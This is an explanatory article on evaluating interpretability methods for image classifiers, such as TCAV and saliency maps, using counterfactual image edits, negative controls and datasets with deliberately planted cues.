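# Testing interpretability methods with counterfactual image edits and negative controls

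## Why explanations need tests with known answers

Researchers use interpretability methods to work out what a trained machine-learning model bases its outputs on. Many of these methods are for image classifiers, which sort photographs into classes. Two methods can give conflicting answers about the same model and photograph. One way to test a method is to run it where the experimenter already knows the answer. The experimenter changes one property of an image, such as its contrast, measures how much the model's output changes, and compares that change with the method's result. The experimenter also runs the method on cases where there should be nothing to find.

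An image classifier uses the pixel values of a photograph to calculate one score per class. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining classifiers without access to their internals, includes an example in which ResNet50, a widely used network, gave one photograph 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". These add up to more than 100%, so that network must have scored each class separately. Many others use a function called softmax to convert their scores so that they sum to one. The raw score for a class, before any such conversion, is its logit.

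The calculation runs through a stack of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list, called the layer's activations. Early layers respond mostly to simple things like edges, and later ones combine these into something closer to objects. Training adjusts the network's weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled photographs. Nobody writes down a rule for what makes a zebra a zebra, so anyone who wants to know whether the network uses the stripes has to infer it afterwards.

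### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the model's output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap over the photograph, called a saliency map. One simple method computes the derivative $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$, where $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$ and $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel at position $(a,b)$. This measures how much the zebra logit, for example, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods, such as *RISE*, do not need access to the network's internals. For the photograph above, *RISE* produces one map for "bird" and a different one for "person".

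A saliency map covers a single photograph. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe two cat pictures whose maps differ in how brightly the ears light up. To judge how much ears matter to the class "cat", somebody would have to look through the maps one at a time and form an impression.

The map also gives only a location. If the zebra's flank lights up, the network could be using the stripes, but it could equally be using the outline of the body or the contrast between black and white. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for the class "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they don't show what makes the dog a husky rather than a flute.

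### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Concept-based explanation starts from a property that people can name, such as striped, red or high-contrast, and tries to measure its effect on a class. Such a property is a concept, and it may or may not affect the model. Kim and colleagues proposed representing a concept as a direction in a network's activations, the concept activation vector or CAV. For stripes, the procedure runs like this:

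1. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The striped things need not be zebras, and the network need not have seen any of these pictures in training.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to some layer $l$ and stores the activations $f_l(x)$. Every photograph is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has numbers.
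3. A linear classifier, which is a flat boundary through that space, learns to separate the striped points from the random ones.
4. The CAV, $v_C^l$, is the arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side.

The network's weights do not change. A small number of pictures can be enough, and for the dumbbell class Kim and colleagues used only 30 per concept from an image search.

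So far there is only a direction that goes with stripes, and nothing about zebras. To connect them, the analyst takes a zebra photograph, finds its point at layer $l$, and works out whether a very small move along the CAV would raise or lower the zebra logit. Write $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$. The rate of change is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

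A positive value means that "more striped", in the network's own coordinates, means "more zebra" for this photograph. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, repeats this for every image in the class and takes the share of positive values:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images with label $k$. If 170 of 200 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.85. A score near 1 means that the concept mostly pushes the class up, a score near 0 that it mostly pushes it down, and 0.5 is neutral.

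The score counts signs and throws away sizes. A derivative a hair above zero weighs as much as an enormous one. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show where this hurts. When a concept has little or no real influence, the derivatives hover around zero and tiny fluctuations in the CAV flip them from one side to the other. More concept photographs steady the CAV, but the score can go on jumping between reruns. (RCAV, a variant from 2021, takes a full step along the CAV and measures how far the output moves.)

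Analysts tend to trust a CAV when its linear classifier is accurate on new photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether this trust is justified in *Probing the Probes*, using ResNet50 and 148 concepts. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier and collected horseless photographs that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier using those photographs in place of the horse photographs. Although the second classifiers had no examples of their concepts, they averaged 74% accuracy on the real task, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of CAV also pointed in rather similar directions. Much of what a "horse" CAV captures is apparently whatever tends to surround horses, which gives reason to doubt that a CAV represents only the concept it is named after. The experiment covers one layer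 of one network with 50 training photographs per class, so the exact gap may not carry over to other settings.

### Why a convincing picture proves little

We can't tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it, even if the map covers the animal or "striped" ranks highest for zebras, because we have no right answer to compare it with. As Yang and Kim (2019) state in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, we do not know which features are important to a network trained on ordinary photographs. A map that traces an object's edges can look very good and have nothing to do with the prediction.

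A heatmap that highlights the zebra in a photo could come from a working method applied to a network that uses the zebra. It could equally come from a network that uses the savannah behind the zebra and a broken method that highlights animals whatever the network does. A heatmap that highlights the savannah is just as ambiguous, since either the network or the method could be at fault. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes this ambiguity and draws the usual distinction between plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect, and faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does. An explanation can have one without the other. A plausible map from a flawed model is the worst combination, because it gives people a reason to trust the model.

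Rudin complains that papers usually show only the map for the correct class, which makes this problem worse. A reader who sees only the husky map can't tell that the flute map is the same. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends building models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. This leaves open what to do about the opaque models already in use.

Researchers have tried to replace human visual judgment of explanations with automatic faithfulness scores. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use evaluation metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. But the criteria can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) deals with cases in which one criterion ranks explanation A above B and another ranks B above A, so the choice of criterion partly decides which explanation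 ranks higher. Experimenters have a firmer basis for judging explanations when they arrange the right answer in advance.

### Two uses and two errors

What counts as the right answer depends on how people want to use the explanation. This way of testing takes its framing from *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), which describes two uses.

One use of explanations is debugging, which means finding out that a model relies on a cue it should not use. The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which describes a classifier for telling huskies from wolves. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. Debugging can concern a whole model before release or a single prediction, such as when a doctor wants to know whether the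 output for one scan rests on the tissue or on the scanner's settings.

The other use is scientific. Researchers want to discover a model's inductive biases, which are its general tendencies to prefer one kind of feature over another, such as texture over shape. They want to know how the model behaves across many images rather than on one scan, and this need not involve a single suspect cue.

In both uses, a method can miss a concept that matters to the model (a false negative) or report one that doesn't (a false positive). In debugging, a false negative means the snow classifier's flaw goes unnoticed. A false positive leads an engineer to repair a model that was fine, or a doctor to discard a sound prediction. For the scientist, a false positive is arguably worse than a false negative, because it enters the literature as a fact about neural networks.

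A concept that correlates with the class can easily produce a false positive, even if the network doesn't use it. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each image held one coloured bar, and they made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network learned not to rely on colour: its prediction stayed the same when they recoloured a bar and changed nothing else. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. They suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably caused this false positive. When they balanced the colours, TCAV correctly rated colour as unimportant.

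Tests need to check for both false positives and false negatives, because a useless method can do well on a test for only one of them. Yang and Kim point out that an attribution method that gave every feature a zero would look excellent on a test for false positives. By the same logic, a method that reported every concept for every class would have no false negatives.

### Edits, explanations and controls

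Recolouring the bars is a counterfactual edit, which changes one concept in a copy of an image and holds the rest fixed. Goyal and colleagues describe the same operation for street scenes. If cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, a network might use the cars to recognise bicycles. To test this, a researcher can edit the cars out of the bicycle pictures and see whether the bicycle score falls. If it barely changes, cars matter little to that class, however often the two occur together.

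A counterfactual explanation sounds like the same thing and is something else. It is an image altered so that the model's output changes, and its purpose is to show a user what would have changed the decision. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the question behind it as what minimal change to the image would flip the prediction. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the standard search as

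$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $x$ is the original image with a positive score, $d$ is a distance, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. In their example, a classifier changes its decision from "blond" to "non-blond" when the search darkens the hair. It also changes when the search adds a beard, which most people would not have guessed.

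In a counterfactual edit, the experimenter chooses which concept to change and then observes whether the classifier's output changes. A counterfactual explanation starts from a desired change in output, and an algorithm searches for an image that produces it. Bender and colleagues warn that this search may exploit a local quirk of the classifier that has little to do with its general behavior. Counterfactual explanations therefore need testing like other explanations, and counterfactual edits are a tool for such tests. An image generator that can switch a concept on and off may be used for both edits and explanations.

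Pfau and colleagues used image edits to test concept-based methods against known answers. For example, they run the model on an image at normal contrast and again with the contrast raised. The change in the output is the model's ground-truth sensitivity to contrast in that image. If the output changed a lot but a method assigns the image a low sensitivity, the method has missed the effect, and the experimenter can count such misses image by image. Pfau and colleagues call this procedure counterfactual augmentation. Others had compared such pairs before, as with the coloured bars. Pfau and colleagues wanted to bring the comparison close to practice, where a user has to decide whether to accept a given prediction.

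To check for false positives, Pfau and colleagues added negative controls, cases in which a sound method should find nothing. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and paired concepts with seemingly unrelated classes, such as texture with the great white shark. A significant result on such a pair counts as a false positive. The correct answer is less certain here than with an image edit, because nobody had measured whether the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the pair because a connection looked unlikely.

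## Image datasets with a planted cue

For a control such as texture and sharks, experimenters can only make an educated guess at the right answer. They have less to guess about when they build the training images themselves. They can add a planted cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, mainly or only to the images of one class. The tag then helps predict the class, so the network may learn to use it. Experimenters can test whether it does by comparing the network's outputs for the same X-ray with and without the tag.

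Photographs are hard to edit cleanly, so researchers usually face a trade-off between realism and ease of editing. They have handled it in different ways.

### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim built their dataset, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), by cutting objects out of photos in one collection, MSCOCO, and pasting them into scenes from another, MiniPlaces. The dataset has ten kinds of object, such as backpacks and dogs, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene 1,000 times, which makes 100,000 images. Yang and Kim scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene's size and put it in a random place. They also removed scene photos that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, so every object of those kinds in the dataset was pasted in.

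Each image has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images. Every object is equally common in every scene, so the presence of a dog doesn't help the scene network predict the correct label.

They then controlled how informative the dog was by building ten smaller training sets with scene labels and varying the commonality $k$, the share of scene classes whose images all contain a dog. At $k=0.1$ only the bamboo forests have dogs, so the dog alone identifies the class. At $k=0.3$ the bedrooms and corn fields have them too, and a dog narrows the ten classes to three. At $k=1.0$ every image has a dog, so its presence doesn't help identify the class. Few other datasets let an experimenter adjust how useful a cue is.

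However, the pictures look pasted. Pfau and colleagues object to images like a backpack floating in a bamboo forest. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, add that people who see such images will readily suspect the background, which makes the images unsuitable for user studies, and that planting more than one bias this way would be difficult. Yang and Kim don't guarantee that a method that does well on BAM will do well on natural photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is reasonable, but it means that a failure on BAM is much more informative than a pass.

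### New textures and raised contrast

Pfau and colleagues wanted the cue to be part of the object, so they kept the outline of each garment in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and replaced its surface with a texture from a Google image search. In the training set of the resulting dataset, Textured Fashion-MNIST, every T-shirt has spirals. "Non-T shirts", presumably Fashion-MNIST's separate class for other shirts, have zigzags, and the remaining classes have dots and stripes.

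The experimenter can vary this cue by degrees by blending textures, for example by giving a T-shirt a surface that is 90% spiral and 10% zigzag. Pfau and colleagues made such blends from the validation images, which the network had not trained on. The change in the T-shirt score between the original and the blend is the network's ground-truth sensitivity to zigzags for that shirt. Colours or pictures of animals can replace textures as the cue.

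The texture predicts the class perfectly, though, so a network could identify the T-shirts by their spirals and ignore the outline without making any errors on the training data. Real biases are rarely such perfect predictors. The new texture also replaces the original fabric's appearance, so the network has fewer legitimate features to use.

Pfau and colleagues built their other, more realistic dataset from CAMELYON16, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some of it cancerous. They raised the contrast of only the cancerous tissue to imitate differences between imaging devices. If most of a hospital's cancer samples came from one scanner, a classifier could learn to recognise the scanner. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a real case in which a classifier for hip fractures relied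 on the type of scanner.

Pfau and colleagues measured sensitivity to contrast by changing the contrast of each image by 3%, which people can hardly see. Softmax scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed by about 0.001 to 0.1 across their benchmark experiments. The edited images are still recognisable as medical images, and an experimenter could use JPEG damage, camera tilt or poor focus instead of the contrast change.

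Saliency maps don't work well for either cue. Contrast is a property of the whole image, so there is no particular region that a correct map should highlight. A texture has a location, but it occupies the same pixels as the garment, so a map can't separate the spirals from the garment's shape.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues chose cues with a known location in the image, so that they could say in advance where a correct map should highlight. The cues are a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of paired vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is much easier to overlook than either, and they class it as non-visible.

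They planted these cues in three datasets. The networks had to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development from infancy to post-puberty, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. A contamination function takes an image, its label and a cue, and adds the cue if the image belongs to the chosen class. In the hand X-rays, for example, it pastes the tag onto every pre-puberty image. Training is otherwise ordinary. For each setting, they trained five networks from different random starting points and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance in any single run.

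These are real X-rays with a small addition, so the networks can learn from medical evidence as well as the planted cue. The experimenters control less than they would with artificial pictures, because they cannot change the bones. A hand X-ray may also contain cues that nobody planted or knows about. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide what counts as irrelevant, which is easy for a hospital tag but could be much harder for a difference in bone density.

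### Rendered animals

Computer graphics let an experimenter control everything in the picture. Sixt and colleagues made a generator called Two4Two, which renders two abstract animals named Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is fixed, and the other slides along the spine, inward for a Peeky and outward for a Stretchy. The position of the sliding pair is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so the two are equally likely between 0.48 and 0.52, and the legs can't be used to tell them apart in that range.

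Sixt and colleagues put this overlap there on purpose, to give the network an incentive to use other cues. They planted two:

- The colour of the animal helps exactly where the legs do not. In the overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Away from the overlap the link fades until colour is random.
- The shape of the blocks does the opposite. Clear Peekies mostly have cubes and clear Stretchies mostly have rounded blocks, but around the overlap the shapes are random. Shape therefore correlates with the class without adding anything to what the legs already show.

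Seven other factors are unrelated to the class: the background colour, the bend of the body, three angles of rotation and two coordinates for the animal's position. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, which makes them hard to separate with a saliency map. Sixt and colleagues designed the images for a user study, so they wanted animals that participants could learn to tell apart in minutes and biases that did not stand out.

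In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth rendered 50 imaginary bird species. Every bird has a neutral body with a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. They drew the species at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four types of feet, nine tails and six sets of wings. They varied the lighting, viewpoint and background objects, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

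All five parts of a FunnyBird are legitimate evidence of its species, so none is a planted cue in the strict sense. But the dataset lets experimenters remove a part without producing a kind of image the network has never seen. Greying out the beak in a photograph does produce such an image, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Hesse and colleagues therefore included birds with missing parts in the training set. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so they counted every species that has all the remaining parts as correct, with equal probability. Because the network has been trained on beakless birds, a change in its output when the beak is removed is more likely to come from the loss of the beak itself.

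Rendered images are the furthest from photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed, so they kept the simpler pictures. Sixt and colleagues expect a method that does poorly on Two4Two to do poorly on natural images with overlapping features. This is the same kind of argument that Yang and Kim make for BAM, and it has the same limitation. (An image generator can produce more natural-looking edits, but it may change other things along with the cue.)

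### Benchmarks for concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts which concepts are present in an image, then uses those concepts to predict the class. A skin cancer model, for example, might first predict whether a lesion has streaks and dots, then combine these predictions into a diagnosis. If the model wrongly predicts streaks, a doctor can correct that value and the model recomputes the diagnosis. The explanation is part of the calculation and doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards, but it is still worth testing whether the predictions actually depend on the listed concepts.

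Suitable data are scarce. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers and found that 72 used CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs whose concept labels contain errors and gaps. When a model does badly on such data, it is hard to tell whether the model or the labels are at fault. The researchers built two synthetic benchmarks in which they know the rule that turns concepts into classes.

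One benchmark consists of pictures of imaginary robots for a model to sort into Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 possible robots, built from nine body parts that each take one of two basic forms. Feet are either pointy or flat and come in ten subtypes, while hands come in six subtypes. The experimenter sets the probability that a given combination of parts is a Glorp, decides how common each robot is, and can keep some subtypes out of the training data. The same robots are also available as text descriptions and as tables. The tables give the true value of every concept, so a model that uses them can't make mistakes in recognising the parts.

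Skirzyński and colleagues used this control to trace a failure to its cause. They trained models on robots with only six of the ten foot subtypes and listed those six as separate concepts, as annotators would if they had seen no others. In the test set, 40% of the robots had unfamiliar feet. Even after the researchers corrected every concept value, the standard concept bottleneck model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Correcting the values could not help because the list had no entry for the unfamiliar feet. When the researchers replaced the six subtypes with the concepts used in the true rule, the model classified 91% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly, compared with 93% of the others.

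The task in the other benchmark is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. A board has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and it is valid only if all 27 are satisfied. The experimenters know the answer because they generate valid boards and then make some of them invalid, for example by swapping two numbers in a column. They can also make the digits harder to read by lowering the resolution. Small recognition errors add up quickly under this rule. If a model misjudges each concept with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, it gets at least one wrong with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$, which is about 24% when $\epsilon$ is 1% and 56% when it is 3%.

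Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks for diagnosis, not for ranking models. They warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic for real data, but expect findings to carry over to real tasks with the same structure. For instance, checking whether every mandatory section of a form is filled in follows the same all-or-nothing rule as the Sudoku boards.

### A planted cue may go unused

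A network may not use a cue planted in its training images. The network that Goyal and colleagues trained on coloured bars, for example, learned not to rely on colour. Anyone who tested explanations on that network assuming that it did would have marked a correct explanation as wrong and TCAV's false positive as a success. Sixt and colleagues note that whether a network relies on a cue also depends on its architecture, its training procedure and even its random starting weights.

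Sometimes the network cannot detect the planted cue. In the robot benchmark, the true rule gives weight to whether a robot has knees, but the concept detectors recognised knees no better than chance. It would therefore be wrong to explain this model's predictions by the knees in the image, even though knees affect the true class.

A cue may be present in a network's activations but have little effect on its output. Skirzyński and colleagues found this with the concept embedding model (CEM), a variant that can pass extra information from the image to its final step. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values for robots with unfamiliar feet, and it told pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. When they trained the classifier on robots with familiar feet instead, its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones was between 30% and 90%. The internal values therefore contained the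 information, but in a form that the rest of the model, which had learned only from familiar feet, could make little use of. The same caution applies to CAVs, because an accurate linear classifier shows only that a concept can be read from the activations.

A network can also use a cue that a perfect classifier would not need. The block shape in Two4Two adds nothing to what the legs already show, yet Sixt and colleagues' network used it to some extent. Experimenters can't infer from a dataset's design which cues a network uses or ignores, so they have to measure this.

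### Removing things from the image

Yang and Kim checked their networks by removing either the objects or the scenes from the images. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but did not lower the scene network's accuracy. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to chance, while the object network kept its accuracy.

The two drops in accuracy, though large, were inevitable. Objects and scenes are independent of each other in BAM, so a picture without its object contains no clue to what the object was, and any network could only guess. The accuracies that held are more informative. The object network still worked with the scenery removed, so it did not need the scenery. This result also addresses the concern about unfamiliar images in this case, since the grey backgrounds were new to the network and did not hurt its accuracy.

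The objects still had some effect on the scene network, even though its accuracy was stable. Without them, its accuracy was slightly higher and its confidence rose for 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly, which makes sense because an object hides part of the scene. Yang and Kim therefore claim only relative importance: an object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and less to the scene network than the scenery it covers.

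For the graded training sets, Yang and Kim removed the dog from the bamboo forest images and measured how much accuracy fell for that class. The drop generally shrank as $k$ rose. This confirms that the networks relied less on the dog as it became less informative, which Yang and Kim would otherwise have had to assume.

Hesse and colleagues remove each part of a bird and use the drop in the score as that part's true importance. They also remove each background object and report the share of these objects whose removal lowers the logit of the correct species by less than 5%. This detects networks that respond to the entire image, for which a map that highlights everything would be correct and would get an undeserved good mark.

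Removing one part at a time can underrate parts that duplicate each other. Suppose a species has a tail and a beak that are both unique to it. A network that uses both will still recognise the bird when one is missing, so each part looks unimportant even though the network would fail if both were removed. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume a simplified model that handles every part separately, and that a real network may not work this way.

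### Adding the cue: the spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues check reliance from the other side, by adding the cue to images that lack it. They take images that the network does not assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and count how many move into that class. With $x$ for a clean image, $x_{+c}$ for the same image with cue $c$ added, and $j$ for the class that had the cue in training, the spurious score of a network $f$ is

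$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\big[\,\arg\max f(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; \arg\max f(x) \neq j\,\big].$$

Suppose a network assigns 1,000 clean hand X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If it switches 900 of them to pre-puberty when the experimenter pastes in the tag, the score is 0.9.

A network that scores above 0.85 for one of the cues counts as a "spurious model", and one that scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class counts as a "normal model". Both kinds are necessary because the spurious models show whether an explanation method finds the cue, and the normal models show whether it raises false alarms.

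Requiring a score of 0.85 limits the tests to networks with a severe defect, in which the tag overrides the evidence of the bones in most X-rays. A network that changed its prediction on 40% of the images would be a serious problem in a hospital, but it belongs to neither group. Such a network may well be harder to expose with explanation methods than the extreme ones in the experiment.

A low spurious score can hide an effect of the tag, because the score counts only changes in the winning class. Suppose the tag raises the probability of pre-puberty from 5% to 40% in every image, but another class always stays ahead. The spurious score is then zero and the network is classed as normal, even though the tag affects it. If a saliency map highlights the tag, the experimenter will record a false alarm, although the map was arguably right. Measuring the change in the logit would show how often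 this happens.

### Changing one factor at a time

Sixt and colleagues trained a network that classified 96.7% of the Two4Two test images correctly. They can re-render a Two4Two scene with one factor changed and the other nine held fixed. They did this for every factor and ran the network on both versions of the scene. For each factor, the table gives how often the predicted class flipped, the median size of the change in the logit, and an $R^2$ value.

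| Factor | Link to the class in training | Flips | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | defines the class | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | planted, adds information | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | planted, adds none | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | none | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (pitch) | none | 3.5% | 0.627 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | none | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
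| Horizontal position | none | 3.4% | 0.581 | 0.000 |
| Vertical position | none | 3.0% | 0.597 | 0.007 |
| Background | none | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (roll) | none | 2.3% | 0.413 | 0.001 |

Changing the leg position has the largest effect, as it should, flipping the classifier's prediction in 41.7% of the pairs. If the new position comes from the whole range, it lands on the other animal's side only about half the time, so even a perfect classifier would flip in roughly 50% of the pairs. Changing the colour has the next largest effect, at 7.1%.

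Lower in the ranking, the flip rates stop being useful. Changing the shape of the blocks flips 3.9% of the predictions, and changing the background flips 2.6%. From these two figures, one would conclude that the network relies on the background about two thirds as much as on the shape. Bending, which is unrelated to the class, comes within 0.3 percentage points of shape. Counting every factor with a flip rate above 2% as relevant would include all ten.

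Counting flipped predictions is misleading because the count depends on how many images have logits near zero. The network predicts one animal when the logit is positive and the other when it is negative. Lowering the logit by 0.5 flips the prediction for an image that started at 0.3, but not for one that started at 4. Any edit that slightly changes the logits will therefore flip the predictions for some borderline images, whether it raises or lowers them.

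Ranking the factors by the size of the logit change does not solve the problem, because shape comes eighth out of ten, behind five factors that have no link to the class.

Shape and background differ in whether the effect has a consistent direction. To measure this, Sixt and colleagues fitted a straight line for each factor that predicts the change in the logit, $\Delta y_i$, from the change in the factor, $\Delta v_i$, over all pairs of images $i$. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the logit changes that the line accounts for:

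$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(\Delta y_i - a - b\,\Delta v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(\Delta y_i - \overline{\Delta y}\right)^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the fitted line and $\overline{\Delta y}$ is the average logit change.

Suppose an experimenter has four image pairs and makes the background redder by 0.4 in two of them and bluer by 0.4 in the other two. In each direction, one logit rises by 0.5 and one falls by 0.5. The median size of the change is 0.5, and a few borderline images might flip. But the direction of the color change doesn't help predict whether the logit will rise or fall, so the best-fit line is flat and $R^2$ is 0. If redder backgrounds instead raise the logit by 0.5 both times and bluer ones lower it by 0.5 both times, the median size is still 0.5, but the line fits perfectly and $R^2$ is 1.

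The real background has an $R^2$ of 0.006, so its influence is almost entirely random in direction. Shape (0.307) shifts the output in a fairly consistent direction, and colour (0.751) does so much more reliably. This fits the design, in which colour is the cue that helps when the legs are ambiguous. It is therefore fair to treat legs, colour and shape as relevant to this network and the remaining factors as irrelevant, as Sixt and colleagues did when marking the answers in their user study.

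They also measured how the edits changed the network's internal features, which a linear classifier adds up with fixed weights in the last step. A new background changed these features more than a new colour did (an average distance of 60.3 compared with 53.8), but only change along the classifier's weight vector affects the logit. The changes due to colour were at an average angle of 85.3 degrees to that vector. Those due to the background were at 89.7 degrees, almost a right angle, so they had little effect on the logit.

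$R^2$ doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a factor that always shifted the logit slightly in the same direction would get a value near 1. It therefore makes sense to read it together with the logit change. $R^2$ also misses effects that aren't roughly linear. If very dark and very bright backgrounds both favoured Stretchy, the upward and downward effects could cancel and leave an $R^2$ near zero. Yaw, which turns the animal through a full circle, is hard to fit with a straight line because 1 degree and 359 degrees are almost the same view but lie at opposite ends of the scale. Its $R^2$ of 0.001 is what one would expect from a factor unrelated to the class, but the value might have been the same if the network did use the viewing angle.

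Averages over many images also don't show what determined a single prediction, which is what a user wants to know. In 2.6% of the pairs, the new background was enough to change the predicted animal. A scientist who studies inductive biases can leave the background out because it isn't part of the network's general strategy, but an explanation that pointed to it would be correct for those images.

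## Scoring explanations against paired image edits

To test an explanation of a single prediction, Pfau and colleagues compare it with the network's ground-truth sensitivity for that image. With $x$ for the image, $x'$ for its counterfactual edit and $p_k$ for the softmax score of class $k$, this is

$$\tilde{s}_k(x) = p_k(x') - p_k(x).$$

The edit is the 3% contrast change in CAMELYON16 and a blend of textures in Textured Fashion-MNIST. If a 10% zigzag blend lowers the T-shirt score of a spiral T-shirt from 0.90 to 0.86, the sensitivity to zigzags for that shirt is −0.04.

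A concept-based method has to estimate this number from the original image alone, because its users ordinarily have no edited copy. Someone who can edit the concept cleanly has little need for the method. The experimenter checks how well the method's scores agree with the measured changes.

### A step inside the network

RCAV imitates the edit inside the network. It moves the image's activations at layer $l$ a distance $\alpha$ along the CAV, runs the remaining layers, and subtracts the old class probability from the new one:

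$$s_{C,k,l}(x) = p_{l,k}\!\left(f_l(x) + \alpha\,\frac{v_C^l}{\lVert v_C^l\rVert}\right) - p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big).$$

Here $p_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the softmax score of class $k$. Dividing the CAV by its length means that $\alpha$ alone sets the distance. Every image's activations move the same distance in the same direction, and the new activations may not correspond to any possible picture.

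Pfau and colleagues train the CAV on 100 to 300 images per concept, using a linear classifier that separates one concept from its alternatives, such as red from green, blue and yellow. The images can come from the validation set, and for red an analyst could take the 100 with the most intense red channel. Each class has to contribute equally to every concept. In the biased CAMELYON16 data, for example, the high-contrast tissue is cancerous, so choosing images without balancing the classes would produce a "contrast" CAV that points from healthy tissue to cancer.

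### Why a slope can mislead

TCAV uses the slope of the output at the image's own activations, which describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a class's output depends on a concept's strength $u$ as $g(u) = u - u^2$, and an image has $u = 0.4$. The slope is $1 - 2u = +0.2$, so the concept appears to raise the class's output. But $g$ peaks at $u = 0.5$ and then falls. An increase of 0.1 in $u$ raises the output from 0.24 to 0.25, an increase of 0.2 leaves it at 0.24, and an increase of 0.4 lowers it to 0.16. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the size of the edit, which the slope does not take into account.

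A slope can also have the right sign and still say little about how much a concept matters. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that a large slope may go with a rise in the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or with a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. They propose integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the image. One choice of baseline is the image's own activations with some of the concept removed. The sum then reduces to a simple difference,

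$$\mathrm{ICS} = p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) - p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) - \lambda v_C^l\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the concept to remove. This is RCAV's subtraction with the step taken backwards.

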